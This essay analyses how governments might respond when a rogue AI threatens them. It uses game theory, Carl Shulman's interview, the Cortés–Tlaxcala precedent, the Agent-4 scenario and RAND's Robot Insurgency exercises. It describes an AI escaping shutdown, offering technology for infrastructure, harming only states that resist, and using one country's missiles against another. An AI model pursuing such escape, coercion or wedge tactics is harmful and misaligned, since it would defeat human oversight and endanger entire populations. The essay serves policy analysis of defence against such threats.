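# Separate deals or collective resistance: how states might respond to threats from a rogue AI

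## The choice between holding together and settling separately

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer correct or shut down. Researchers more often write about loss of control, a wider idea. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that phrase for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whether because people passively ceded it or because the systems actively undermined it. Full loss of control remains hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this. The Singapore document, from August, describes evidence about particular component capabilities, not evidence that present systems could cause a full loss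 of control.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that a witness from RAND, an American policy research organisation, urged lawmakers to think through their response to an AI system autonomous enough to count as "an independent actor on the global stage". Such a system could bargain with states. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI might threaten several states at once and offer each of them favours.

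The states would then have two broad options. Collective resistance means the threatened states refuse the AI's terms together and share the burden of opposing it. A separate deal is an agreement one threatened state makes with the AI without the others. Real governments would no doubt stall, or resist on some points and give way on others, but the two pure responses show the difficulty more clearly.

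Governments face this choice only if they believe the threats. Each has to think that the AI can do the harm, that the AI and not some rival state is behind it, and that the other states are in the same position. This is a strong assumption. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which participants played senior American national security officials during a massive cyberattack. The participants learned only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. The exercises included only one government, so they offer no evidence on how several would deal with one another. They do suggest that governments may not agree on what choice they face until they settle attribution (who is responsible for an attack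 or a threat).

### Two states and one threat

Suppose two states of equal strength face the same AI, and each outcome is scored by how good it is for a state overall. If both resist, they contain the AI and each gets 10. If only one resists, it fails, suffers for it and gets 0, while the state that settled gets 6. If both settle, each gets 4. The figures are illustrative, but both their order and the distances between them matter.

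A government's better choice depends on how likely it thinks the other state is to resist. Let p be that chance. Resisting brings 10p on average. Settling brings 6 with chance p and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 + 2p. Resisting is at least as good when 10p ≥ 4 + 2p, that is, when p is one half or more. A government that puts the chance at 60% expects 6 from resisting and 5.2 from settling, so it resists. At 40% it expects 4 from resisting and 4.8 from settling, so it settles.

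Neither government here wants to betray the other, since each prefers 10 to 6. Both may still end up with 4 simply because each expected the other to settle. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if and only if the other does. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the name to Amartya Sen's 1967 work and the idea to a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms gives a share of the deer a value of 4, a hare 3, and a solitary deer hunt 0. With these values, a hunter should stay only if he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that his partner will stay, so a hunter who thinks the chance is 50% goes after the hare.

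*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies the stag hunt to states and describes how the hunters can stop cooperating even though nobody's preferences have changed. One hunter may fear that another has not understood the situation, cannot control himself when he sees a rabbit, or distrusts another member of the group. If he voices this suspicion, the others become more likely to fear that he will leave, and so more likely to leave themselves, which makes it more reasonable for him to leave.

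Suppose the AI improves its terms for a state that settles while the other resists, from 6 to 8. Settling now brings 4 + 4p, and the threshold rises from one half to two thirds. If the AI raises the figure to 12, settling brings 4 + 8p, which exceeds the 10p from resisting for every possible value of p. A state that settles then gets 12 instead of 10 if the other resists, and 4 instead of 0 if the other settles. The states are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by settling whatever the other does, although both would do better if both resisted.

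| Lone settler's payoff | Other state resists: resist / settle | Other state settles: resist / settle | Chance of the other resisting at which resistance pays | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 / 6 | 0 / 4 | 1/2 or more | Assurance game |
| 8 | 10 / 8 | 0 / 4 | 2/3 or more | Assurance game |
| 12 | 10 / 12 | 0 / 4 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2009) illustrates the difference with two men sitting side by side in a rowboat. In the assurance game, each man has one oar. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each will row if he expects the other to. If instead each man has his own pair of oars, so that either can bring the boat in alone, and the trip is hardly worth the effort, each would rather let the other row.

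### Trust and temptation

If a state that settles alone gets 6 or 8, the states have a problem of trust. A government convinced that its partner will resist has enough reason to resist too, so shared intelligence, visible preparations and frank talk between leaders may be enough. If a state that settles alone gets 12, the problem is temptation. Certainty that the partner will resist reduces the advantage of settling from 4 to 2 but does not remove it, so the states need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for settling or a reward for continuing to resist.

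Even in the assurance game, a promise to resist is weaker evidence of a state's intentions than it appears. A state that has privately decided to settle gets 6 if its partner resists and only 4 if its partner settles too. It therefore wants its partner to resist whether or not it plans to do so itself, which gives it a reason to promise resistance either way. A pledge is more credible if the state also does something burdensome, such as moving forces that it would have kept at home if it were about to settle.

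The temptation to settle separately can weaken if the states expect to face the same choice again. Skyrms works through a prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round each time and two strategies, always defecting and cooperating until the other player defects. Over the whole sequence, this becomes an assurance game. In the example where a state gets 12 by settling while the other resists, the same method gives two states that keep resisting 25 each and two that always settle 10 each. If one always settles and the other starts by resisting, the settler gets 18 and the resister 6. Resisting is then the better choice for a state that sees a chance of more than 4/11, a little over a third, that its partner will resist. The calculation assumes that the next round looks like the last one, which a rogue AI might prevent. If each settlement makes the AI stronger, or if a single refusal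 ends the state that refused, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone for settling.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier laboratory experiments on two-player assurance games, with 970 participants, and added a new one. Players cooperated more when the threshold was lower, meaning they needed less confidence in the other player to make cooperation worthwhile. But the threshold alone did not reliably predict how many would cooperate. Among the earlier games with thresholds between one half and nine tenths, the share of players who cooperated in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. In the new experiment, students played sixteen such games at once against strangers. In the game with a threshold of two thirds, cooperation fell from 44% in the first round to 10% in the fifteenth. Other students played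 a single game at a time, with a threshold of about 62%, and their cooperation rose to high levels with experience. Among the students playing sixteen games at once, cooperation in that same game fell from 47% to 20%.

The players were anonymous, could not talk to one another, and had about 35 dollars at stake, so the percentages should not be applied to governments. But it seems that groups of governments, too, could reach opposite outcomes under identical incentives, and that their choices would depend on the setting as well as the payoffs.

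### Which game the states are in

The threshold has a simple general form. Write R for what a state gets when both resist, P when both settle, S when it resists alone and T when it settles alone. As long as R exceeds T and P exceeds S, resistance pays when the chance of the other's resisting is at least

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a state loses by resisting alone, and R − T is what it loses by settling alone. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely as mutual cooperation brings greater gains, as exploitation hurts the victim less and benefits the exploiter less, and as a general breakdown of cooperation does more harm. Each of these changes lowers the threshold. He argued that cooperation also becomes more likely when each side has a higher expectation that the other will cooperate, which raises p without changing the threshold. In the case of a rogue AI, three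 facts largely determine the four payoffs.

The choice depends partly on whether resistance can win. The 10 for joint resistance is best read as an average, for example of a victory worth 20 and a defeat worth nothing, at even odds. If the odds of victory fall to 35%, joint resistance is worth 7. With 6 for the lone settler, the probability a state must assign to the other resisting before it resists too then rises from one half to four fifths. With 8 for the lone settler, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the AI has not improved its offer. Below 20%, joint resistance is worth less than the 4 each state gets when both settle, so settling is better for both and is not a failure of cooperation. Two governments that disagree about the odds may therefore be playing different games, even if both understand their own interests.

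The choice also depends on how much each state's help matters. If resistance would collapse without a particular state, that state gets only what the AI gives it when it settles. If the others can win without it, it may get both the AI's favour and the benefits of victory, so its payoff from settling while others resist (T) can easily exceed its payoff from resisting with them (R). If a state is strong enough to win unaided, its payoff from resisting alone (S) might be 5 instead of 0. With T at 6, resisting is then better whatever the other state does.

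Trust is harder to sustain among more states. Skyrms quotes Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand persons hardly could, because the problem of trust multiplies with more people. Suppose eight states face the payoffs of the first example, and resistance fails if even one of them settles. If each state thinks every other is 90% likely to hold, and treats these chances as independent, it puts the chance that all seven others hold at about 48%, just short of the 50% it needs for holding to be worthwhile. So when every member is indispensable, states have little temptation to settle while the others resist, but doubts about one another can easily lead them to settle. When a coalition can spare some members, doubt is less of a problem and temptation is a greater one.

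The last factor is what a lone settler gets, which the AI can influence because it writes the offer. It may not even have to deliver the 12, because if both states settle to get it, each ends up with 4. (With three or more states, an adversary can use unequal offers to still greater effect.) The threatened states also have some influence over the payoffs, especially over what happens to a member left resisting alone. Jervis gives an example from the 1970s. A proposed guarantee promised white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country, and he reasoned that it would make them more likely to stay, because it reduced what they would lose by being among the last to leave. A coalition that insured a lone resister in this way, so that it got 2 instead of 0, would lower the threshold in the first example from one half to one third. But a state tempted by 12 would still do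 better by settling.

Scholars dispute how much such small games can tell us about diplomacy. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problems they are applied to, and that better models would deal with how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. This criticism has force, because governments talk, delay, sign treaties and watch what others do before they move, and the two-state example includes none of that. Still, officials do sometimes rank outcomes much as the games suppose. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built railways towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, but it left out the possibility that neither side would.

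### Public goods, externalities and commitment

A public good is a benefit that all members of a group enjoy whether or not they contributed to it. The defeat of a rogue AI would be a public good for any states that the AI would otherwise have gone on to threaten. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) notes that game theorists usually model the provision of public goods, such as national defence, as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but that some cases are assurance games. The temptation to leave the effort to others, familiar from alliances, is strongest when a state thinks the others will manage without it.

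An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser does not bear. In the example with the 12, a state that abandons a resisting partner gains 2, and the partner loses 10. A government that counts only its own people's welfare will ignore that loss.

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot make a binding promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Both the AI and the states face this problem. The AI may promise to treat a settling state well and have no reason to do so once the resistance is gone, in which case the values 6, 8 and 12 are all too high. The states may promise one another to hold together, but as Jervis observes of decision makers, "they cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path."

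The example takes the payoffs as given, but most of the difficulty lies in working out where they come from. What could a rogue AI offer or threaten, and would it treat every state alike? Does it matter if the weapons behind the threat belong to another country? Can an adversary break up a group whose members would all rather hold together, and would it honour the deals it made to do so? History offers evidence on how allies have shared costs, when members of wartime coalitions have left their partners to fight on, and when great powers have secured peace by giving up a smaller state's territory. It also matters who decides, since a leader who fears for his office or his life, or a government already working with the stronger power, may not weigh the payoffs as the country would. And can states that distrust each other more than they fear the AI join forces in time?

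## What a rogue AI could offer and threaten, state by state

Carl Shulman's interview with Patel, published in June 2023, contains an unusually full account of the terms a rogue AI might put to governments. Shulman supposed that the AI could already kill most of the people in any country. Governments would then have to deal with it as they would with a nuclear power, rather than a criminal or a disobedient employee. They might know which server farms it ran on and still not dare to destroy them. Its opening demand could sound modest, since governments would only have to leave it alone while it built infrastructure that could run without people.

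Patel objected that governments would see where this was heading, and would rather lose most of their population than lose all power to the AI. Shulman replied that a leader would be weighing certain death now against a chance of catching up later, or of the AI's promises turning out to be true. He argued only that a government could not easily tell whether they were true. Shulman seems right about most leaders. Patel's choice requires a government to accept a certain catastrophe to avoid one it only expects, and few would do that while they seemed to have another option.

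### Harm that spares those who surrender

The AI would have more leverage if it could choose whom to hurt. Shulman described a scenario in which the AI launched an attack and also controlled the protection against it, so that those who surrendered would live while everyone else died. He thought that large numbers of people, seeing this happen around them, might surrender themselves or their states.

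The first two-state example shows how much it matters whether the AI can choose which states to harm. In that example, joint resistance was worth 10 to each state and settling alone was worth 6. Suppose the AI can now inflict further harm worth 3. If the harm falls on both states as soon as either resists, joint resistance is worth 7, a lone resister gets −3, and the state that settled gets 3. A state then does at least as well by resisting if it puts the chance that its partner will resist at 7/11 (about 64%) or more, compared with one half before. If the harm falls only on states that resist, a state that settles alone keeps its 6 and the threshold rises to 7/8.

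The gap widens as the threat grows. If the AI threatens harm worth 5 to everyone, the threshold is 9/13, about 69%. If the same harm falls only on resisters, joint resistance is worth 5 while a state that settles alone still gets 6, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI that can only hurt everyone may frighten governments out of resisting, but it gives none of them a reason to abandon a partner that is certain to hold firm. Selective harm can give them that reason even if the AI offers nothing.

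However, the AI could not easily limit the harm to states that refused its terms. A government that had settled might pass the AI's protection to an ally, or resisting states might learn to copy it. To get states to surrender, the AI would also have to claim responsibility for the attack, which would remove the doubt about who was responsible that divided the players in the exercises by Smith and colleagues.

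### Technology in return for infrastructure

The other source of leverage Shulman described was a reward. If the United States and its allies led in AI and an AI escaped their control, it could offer the most advanced AI capabilities in existence to governments outside that group, such as North Korea, China and Russia. In return, it would ask for physical infrastructure and workers so that it could build robots or server farms under its own control. He thought lagging powers might give a great deal for this, especially if the great powers distrusted one another so much that they had already failed to take precautions with AI. To overcome suspicion, the AI could first hand over something that was immediately useful and easy to verify. It could also warn that if the government refused, the leading powers would pull further ahead or someone else would take the deal.

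The same offer from a rogue AI can be worth accepting for one state and not for another, even if both believe exactly the same things about the AI. A state that helps defeat the AI gains roughly a return to the world as it was. That may be worth 10 to a leading power, but only 5 to a state that expects to be poor, isolated or at a rival's mercy in that world. If any state that settles alone with the AI gets 6, the second state faces a prisoner's dilemma.

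Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that needed servers, but he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a bargain if they knew an AI was offering it. Shulman gave reasons to doubt this. The AI could argue that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, that it was not hostile to humanity, that treating its helpers well afterwards would take few of its resources, and that others might accept the offer. It could combine its offers with threats of destruction and threats to leaders personally. It might also negotiate better than any human and have far more secret information.

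The AI's account of its own good intentions will persuade mainly governments that already want to believe it. Its superhuman skill in negotiation is an assumption, and Shulman himself said a little later that people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion and that none of these tools was "a magic weapon". The point about other governments is stronger, because it could persuade even a government that thinks the bargain is bad. If the AI is going to find a host anyway, a state that refuses saves nobody and gives up its share. But a state's refusal does matter if all the others are refusing, because its acceptance would give the AI a foothold.

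Patel's hope depends on every government refusing. If thirty governments receive the offer and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is about 21%. In practice they would consult each other, and allies might refuse as a bloc, so unanimous refusal is more likely than this figure suggests. Still, an AI that can approach every government may find one foolish enough to accept, even if most would refuse.

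It is harder to say whether one state's acceptance would be enough. Shulman thought that an AI able to improve its allies' weapons and intelligence would need fewer allies, and that those allies might quickly become too dangerous to attack. He also said that an AI would be most vulnerable early on, when it depends on large server farms that others can identify. An AI that has to ask for infrastructure does not yet have enough of it, so a separate deal is most valuable to the AI when other states could most easily undo it, provided they act before the host has grown strong.

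### Cortés and Tlaxcala

Shulman's historical precedent was the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local enemies of the Aztecs supplied most of the force. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had worked through the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up at most slightly over 1% of the army. The archaeologist David Carballo, in a post for Oxford University Press (2021), also calls it a myth that just 500 Spaniards toppled the empire.

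Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and diplomatic cunning can sometimes conquer a much larger society. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He also warned that he was not a historian and that the historical cases prove nothing about AI.

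In Kokotajlo's summary of how city-states responded to Cortés, many remained loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to stay neutral, and some joined him and later abandoned him. His most famous ally was Tlaxcala, a province of about 150,000 people that, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, the Aztecs had blockaded but never subdued.

Kokotajlo places the alliance with Tlaxcala in 1520, after the Spaniards had fled the Aztec capital. The historian Charles Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, a lecture published in 1954, dates it to 1519 and describes a less willing ally. The Tlaxcalans took the Spaniards' arrival as a hostile act, fought them in bloody battles, and changed sides only after losing. Cempoala and other towns had already joined Cortés by then, so Tlaxcala had resisted alone. Cortés's letter to Charles V, in an excerpt published by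 Fitch (2004), supports this order of events. It describes how the Tlaxcalan captain general came with about fifty notables to ask for friendship and pardon, saying that they had already fought with all their strength by day and night.

Cortés's promises are harder to establish. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* gives the usual version, in which Tlaxcala would keep a separate identity and receive privileges that other indigenous peoples did not have, in return for allegiance to the Spanish king and acceptance of Catholicism. But Gibson found that the Crown granted almost all the privileges in response to petitions from the Tlaxcalans, who apparently never told Philip II that they had fought the Spaniards in 1519. According to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, the city government decided around 1552 to commission the Lienzo de Tlaxcala,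 an epic pictorial history, as part of an effort to influence the Crown. Later accounts of the bargain were therefore partly shaped by decades of Tlaxcalan lobbying, and may describe more generous terms than Cortés offered.

Gibson found that many of the Tlaxcalans' long list of privileges were purely honorary, and that others lapsed quickly or never took effect. The most important exempted them from tribute, yet they paid it year after year from 1521. Another excused them from labour drafts outside the province, yet they worked in the Atlixco valley and on Puebla's cathedral like their neighbours. They did keep their own government for a time. Around 1550 a vigorous Indian council protected the province against Spanish intrusion and preserved much of the old relationship between nobles and commoners. Gibson even had the impression that the nobles were sometimes exploiting the Spaniards rather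 than the reverse, though he did not say this of the commoners.

By the end of the century this had collapsed. The Indian population had fallen sharply while Spanish and mestizo settlers had multiplied. Officials kept granting land in Tlaxcala despite royal orders, and the newcomers' livestock damaged the crops. The Indian government could no longer pay its increased tribute, and its officials went to prison for the debt. For many months the province had no working government. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* displays a collection of the royal concessions dated 1732–1808 and notes that the Tlaxcalans continued for centuries to remind the Crown of their services.

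Kokotajlo wrote that the Spanish betrayed their allies in violation of treaties, while Shulman spoke of gradual subjugation. Gibson's account fits Shulman's description better. The Tlaxcalan nobility had about thirty years of real but limited autonomy, then lost it mainly through depopulation and settlement. The promises failed without the Crown ever having to renounce them, though this doesn't settle whether an AI would have better reasons to keep its word.

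Some readers of Kokotajlo's post thought that disease rather than diplomacy explained the conquest, and one cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had got quite far, that it struck his allies as well as his enemies, and that the Aztecs still defended their capital with a huge army. He also pointed to the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from disease. So disease cannot be the whole explanation, though an epidemic during a war can do more damage than the death toll suggests, because it also disrupts command and the harvest. Disease may have mattered more to the fate of the allies. Kokotajlo wondered whether it had allowed the Spanish to dominate them after Tenochtitlan fell, and Gibson's description of Tlaxcala in 1600 suggests that it did help, since the province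 weakened as its population fell.

Another objection is that the native peoples may have been using Cortés. According to SuperSummary, a study guide, the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* treats the war as a "civil" and "local" one, with the Spaniards as one factor among many. Tlaxcala joined because it expected the alliance to bring down the Aztecs, and Cortés presented this as his own strategy. Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* quotes Carballo as saying that native peoples coached Cortés "all the time", and reports that he learned about the Tlaxcalans from the Totonacs. If this is right, a rogue AI might not need much cunning to find clients, because governments with old enemies might seek it out.

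Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were enemies before Cortés landed, so Tlaxcala did not desert a coalition when it settled. The case shows a good deal about how an outsider can profit from existing hostilities, but little about whether states on good terms would abandon one another. The Tlaxcalans also had no earlier example like theirs to learn from, as a government today would. But they were not stupid, to use Patel's word, because the Aztecs were blockading them, they had just lost to the Spanish, and the alliance promised relief from both.

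### The likeliest buyers

A government that is losing a war has the most obvious reason to accept a rogue AI's offer. If it expects to fall within months, it has little reason to care what the AI may do to it in ten years. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, studies the wars that put governments in this position, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. Researchers usually assume that such wars matter far less for catastrophic risk than a war between great powers. The paper examines three hypotheses that would cast doubt on this assumption: that smaller wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI.

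For the first hypothesis, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers get involved, the chance that the war then escalates, and the chance that nobody calms it down. Their evidence includes the 61 state-based conflicts recorded in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946, and current wars such as Sudan's, which involves six outside states. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts by their chance of success and their severity, and cite the spread of drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. They conclude that the usual assumption is poorly supported on both counts. But they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size, and they don't estimate the risk from great-power war for comparison.

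They call the loss-of-control hypothesis the most speculative and do not try to quantify it. They reason that a government at war, pressed for time and short of resources, may deploy AI systems before making them safe. A state whose institutions are weakening may also hand over intelligence, coordination and decision-making to AI, and the confusion of war may make a failure harder to notice and stop. This depends on such governments getting access to very capable systems, and the effect could shrink or reverse if AI supported human decision-makers instead of replacing them.

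The paper is discussing governments that use AI recklessly here, not governments that bargain with an AI nobody controls. The motive could be the same, since in both cases a government short of time and people accepts a risk it would otherwise refuse, but this is an inference from the least certain of the three hypotheses. The first hypothesis may matter too, because great powers that back opposite sides in smaller wars will find it harder to resist an AI together, and those wars also produce desperate governments to which the AI can make offers.

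In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set mostly in 2027, a rogue AI's main clients are states that lag in AI or are under sanctions. The AI, called Agent-4, has already escaped when the American government orders its shutdown. It spreads copies of itself across the internet and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It concedes that they are right not to trust it completely but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says that they will be able to watch everything it does and switch it off, and that countries that decline its offer will fall behind those that accept.

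The United States responds by threatening any host country with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also sets aside 15% of its AI computing capacity for countries that let American auditors inspect their large data centres. Its closest allies, which also get a limited vote on major AI decisions, quickly agree, and some other countries take the computing capacity. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously begin to use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

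This list of hosts is plausible. More trade restrictions would be a weak threat to Russia and Iran, which are already under heavy sanctions. Brazil and India are neither isolated nor losing a war, but the hosts see the American offer as a way of keeping them dependent, whereas Agent-4 gives them a powerful system of their own. The scenario also suggests a better answer to Patel than Shulman gave him. These governments at first agree only to a trial that they believe they can stop, not to help an AI build robot armies. Many put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and missiles only later, when rising crime, which it has secretly encouraged, and fear of war have made them desperate.

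The scenario is only its author's considered guess at what is most likely. Kokotajlo, who was heavily involved in choosing the events, found the upheaval and the treaty that follows it a bit too fast and too optimistic, but added that such things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Because he also wrote the conquistador essay, the scenario should not count as independent support for the idea that an AI would win allies this way.

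The governments most willing to deal may not be the ones an AI wants most. Agent-4 writes to governments because they control most of the computing capacity and electricity, and a besieged or embargoed country is likely to have few advanced chips and little power to spare. A middle-sized country with large data centres and a strong fear of dependence would be a more useful host. It would also be easier for other states to influence, because it has trade to lose and might accept a better offer from them.

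## Threatening one country with another country's weapons

A rogue AI might control the weapons of a country that, unlike a host government, never agreed to deal with it, and use them to threaten another country. Suppose it controls country A's missiles and tells country B that it will fire them unless B accepts its terms.

Governments usually answer such threats with deterrence, a promise to do so much damage in return that the attack would not be worth making. This works only if whoever decides on the attack also suffers the retaliation. If B destroys A's cities in retaliation, the AI loses nothing it cares about, unless it depends on power stations or data centres there. It may even gain, because the war would leave A and B weaker and less able to oppose it.

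B can still warn A that it will hold A responsible for any missile that leaves A's territory, which gives A a good reason to guard its weapons. But once A has lost control of them, the threat no longer deters anyone, and carrying it out would kill people who could no longer prevent the attack. B could threaten the AI's servers instead, but only if it knew where they were, and they might be in a third country or in B itself.

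A is a victim too, because it has lost command of its own forces and the AI may be blackmailing it with them. It is also the obvious suspect, since a government that wanted to extort something from B without taking the blame could pretend that an AI had seized its missiles. But A is also best placed to help, because its officers know where the weapons are, how they work and which ones they might still be able to disable by hand. If B treats A as the culprit and attacks, it may kill the officers whose help it most needs.

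### When B should work with A

A simple model shows how B might weigh these roles. Let L be B's loss if the weapons hit it. B can attack A's arsenal, which removes a share d of the danger but starts a war that brings B a loss of W. Or it can work with A to disable the weapons or recover control of them. Suppose working together succeeds with chance s if the AI is behind the threat, and never succeeds if A's government is. Let q be B's estimate of the chance that the AI is behind it. Assume for now that the weapons will certainly hit B if it does nothing.

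Attacking then costs B an average of W + (1 − d)L, and working with A costs it (1 − qs)L. Cooperation is cheaper when

q × s > d − W/L.

The right-hand side is the share of the danger that an attack would remove, minus the loss from the war as a fraction of the loss B is trying to avoid. Take L = 100, W = 40, d = 0.8 and s = 0.5. If B attacks, its expected loss is 60, whoever is behind the threat. If B is 90% sure that the AI is behind it, working with A gives an expected loss of 55, so B cooperates. If B is only 60% sure, working with A gives an expected loss of 70, so B attacks. B attacks whenever it is less than 80% sure that the AI is responsible, so it may go to war with a country that it thinks is probably innocent.

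| Change from the first example | Chance that the AI is responsible (q) above which B works with A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Working with A succeeds more often (s = 0.8) | 0.5 |
| Working with A succeeds less often (s = 0.3) | None, so B attacks |
| The war costs B less (W = 20) | None, so B attacks |
| A's arsenal is harder to destroy (d = 0.5) | 0.2 |

Being certain that the AI is to blame therefore does not always stop B from attacking A. B still attacks if joint action has only a 30% chance of working, or if A is so weak that B would lose only 20 in a war with it. A is safest if B cannot easily destroy its weapons, but this also makes those weapons more useful to the AI. A can also protect itself by raising s in advance, for example by planning with B how they would disable a weapon that neither government controlled.

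If B is unsure who is responsible, A's denial will not help much, because a guilty government would also blame an AI. A can provide better evidence by doing something that a guilty government would be reluctant to do, such as letting B's officers into its command posts. Suppose B starts out 60% sure that the AI is responsible, and thinks that an innocent A would let its officers in 80% of the time and a guilty A 20% of the time. If A lets them in, B's confidence rises to about 86%, enough for it to cooperate in the first example. If A refuses, it falls to about 27%. But 80% is a high estimate for an innocent A, because many innocent governments would hesitate to show a rival their most secret installations, particularly a rival that was thinking of bombing them.

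### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the AI will carry out its threat. If B thinks this is only 50% likely, its average loss is 50 if it does nothing and also 50 if it attacks A (the war, plus a fifth of the remaining danger). B then gains nothing by attacking, even if A's government is behind the threat. Doubt about whether the threat is serious therefore makes B less likely to attack A, unlike doubt about who is making the threat, which makes an attack more likely.

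It also treats the damage B would suffer in a war as fixed, when much of that damage would come from A's retaliation. A government that has lost control of its missiles can't fire back with those that survive an attack, though it may have other forces and allies. War may therefore be less damaging for B if A is innocent. Suppose the damage to B is 70 against a guilty A and 30 against an innocent one, with the other figures as in the first example. Attacking is then better for B at every value of q short of certainty, where the two choices are equally bad. The figures are invented, but they suggest that evidence of A's innocence might not help A much if it is also evidence that A cannot defend itself.

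If A expected an attack, it might disperse its remaining forces or put them on alert while B was still deciding, and B could easily take this for preparation to strike. Each government might then decide to attack first, although neither had wanted a war.

B's third choice is to pay the AI. Suppose the AI's terms cost B 20 and B thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will keep its word. Paying then costs 50 on average, less than either attacking A or working with it, even when B is 90% sure that the AI is responsible. B doesn't need to know who is behind the demand, as long as whoever receives the payment controls the weapons. A government that can't work out who is responsible in time may find this very attractive. But the AI would keep A's weapons and could use them to threaten the next country.

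The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, expected most governments to give way in a similar position. He wrote that in a world where many countries had nuclear weapons, an aggressor might need only an ultimatum, and the other side would then have to back down or launch an attack itself. A competent aggressor should be able to make attacking look worse than backing down, and "between accommodation and thermonuclear war, most will choose accommodation." Kahn was thinking of an aggressor with its own weapons and territory. B's choice is harder because its attack would not hit the party that made the threat.

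### The Robot Insurgency exercises

The closest thing to a test of B's position is Robot Insurgency, a set of four exercises that Smith and colleagues ran over two months beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. They counted 50 participants, of whom seven were current or former principals (the most senior officials), ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a good deal. The fourth group had three principals, eight staff and no analysts, while the third had no principals, and nine of its twelve members were junior analysts.

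Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players sat as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. The players received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through systems around the world and begun to take control of factories, but the agents' goals were unknown.

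The players' responses depended on the culprit, and they conflicted most clearly over China. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

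China's position here is much like A's in the model, because it is both the leading suspect and a partner the Americans could not easily do without. Much as the model would predict, the players wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly, which would make q more reliable, and a back channel to China before any crisis, which would raise s. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. The model gives the same result if B's possible loss grows while the cost of war stays the same. With L at 200 instead of 100, B attacks A even when it is certain that the AI is to blame.

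Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, or isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The players called these no-regret options. They help while a government is still trying to establish the facts, but they would not remove A's missiles from the AI's control.

Even after they learned about the AI, the players remained wary of other governments and asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. One group also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable. This matters for A and B because their cooperation depends on each believing that it is really talking to the other.

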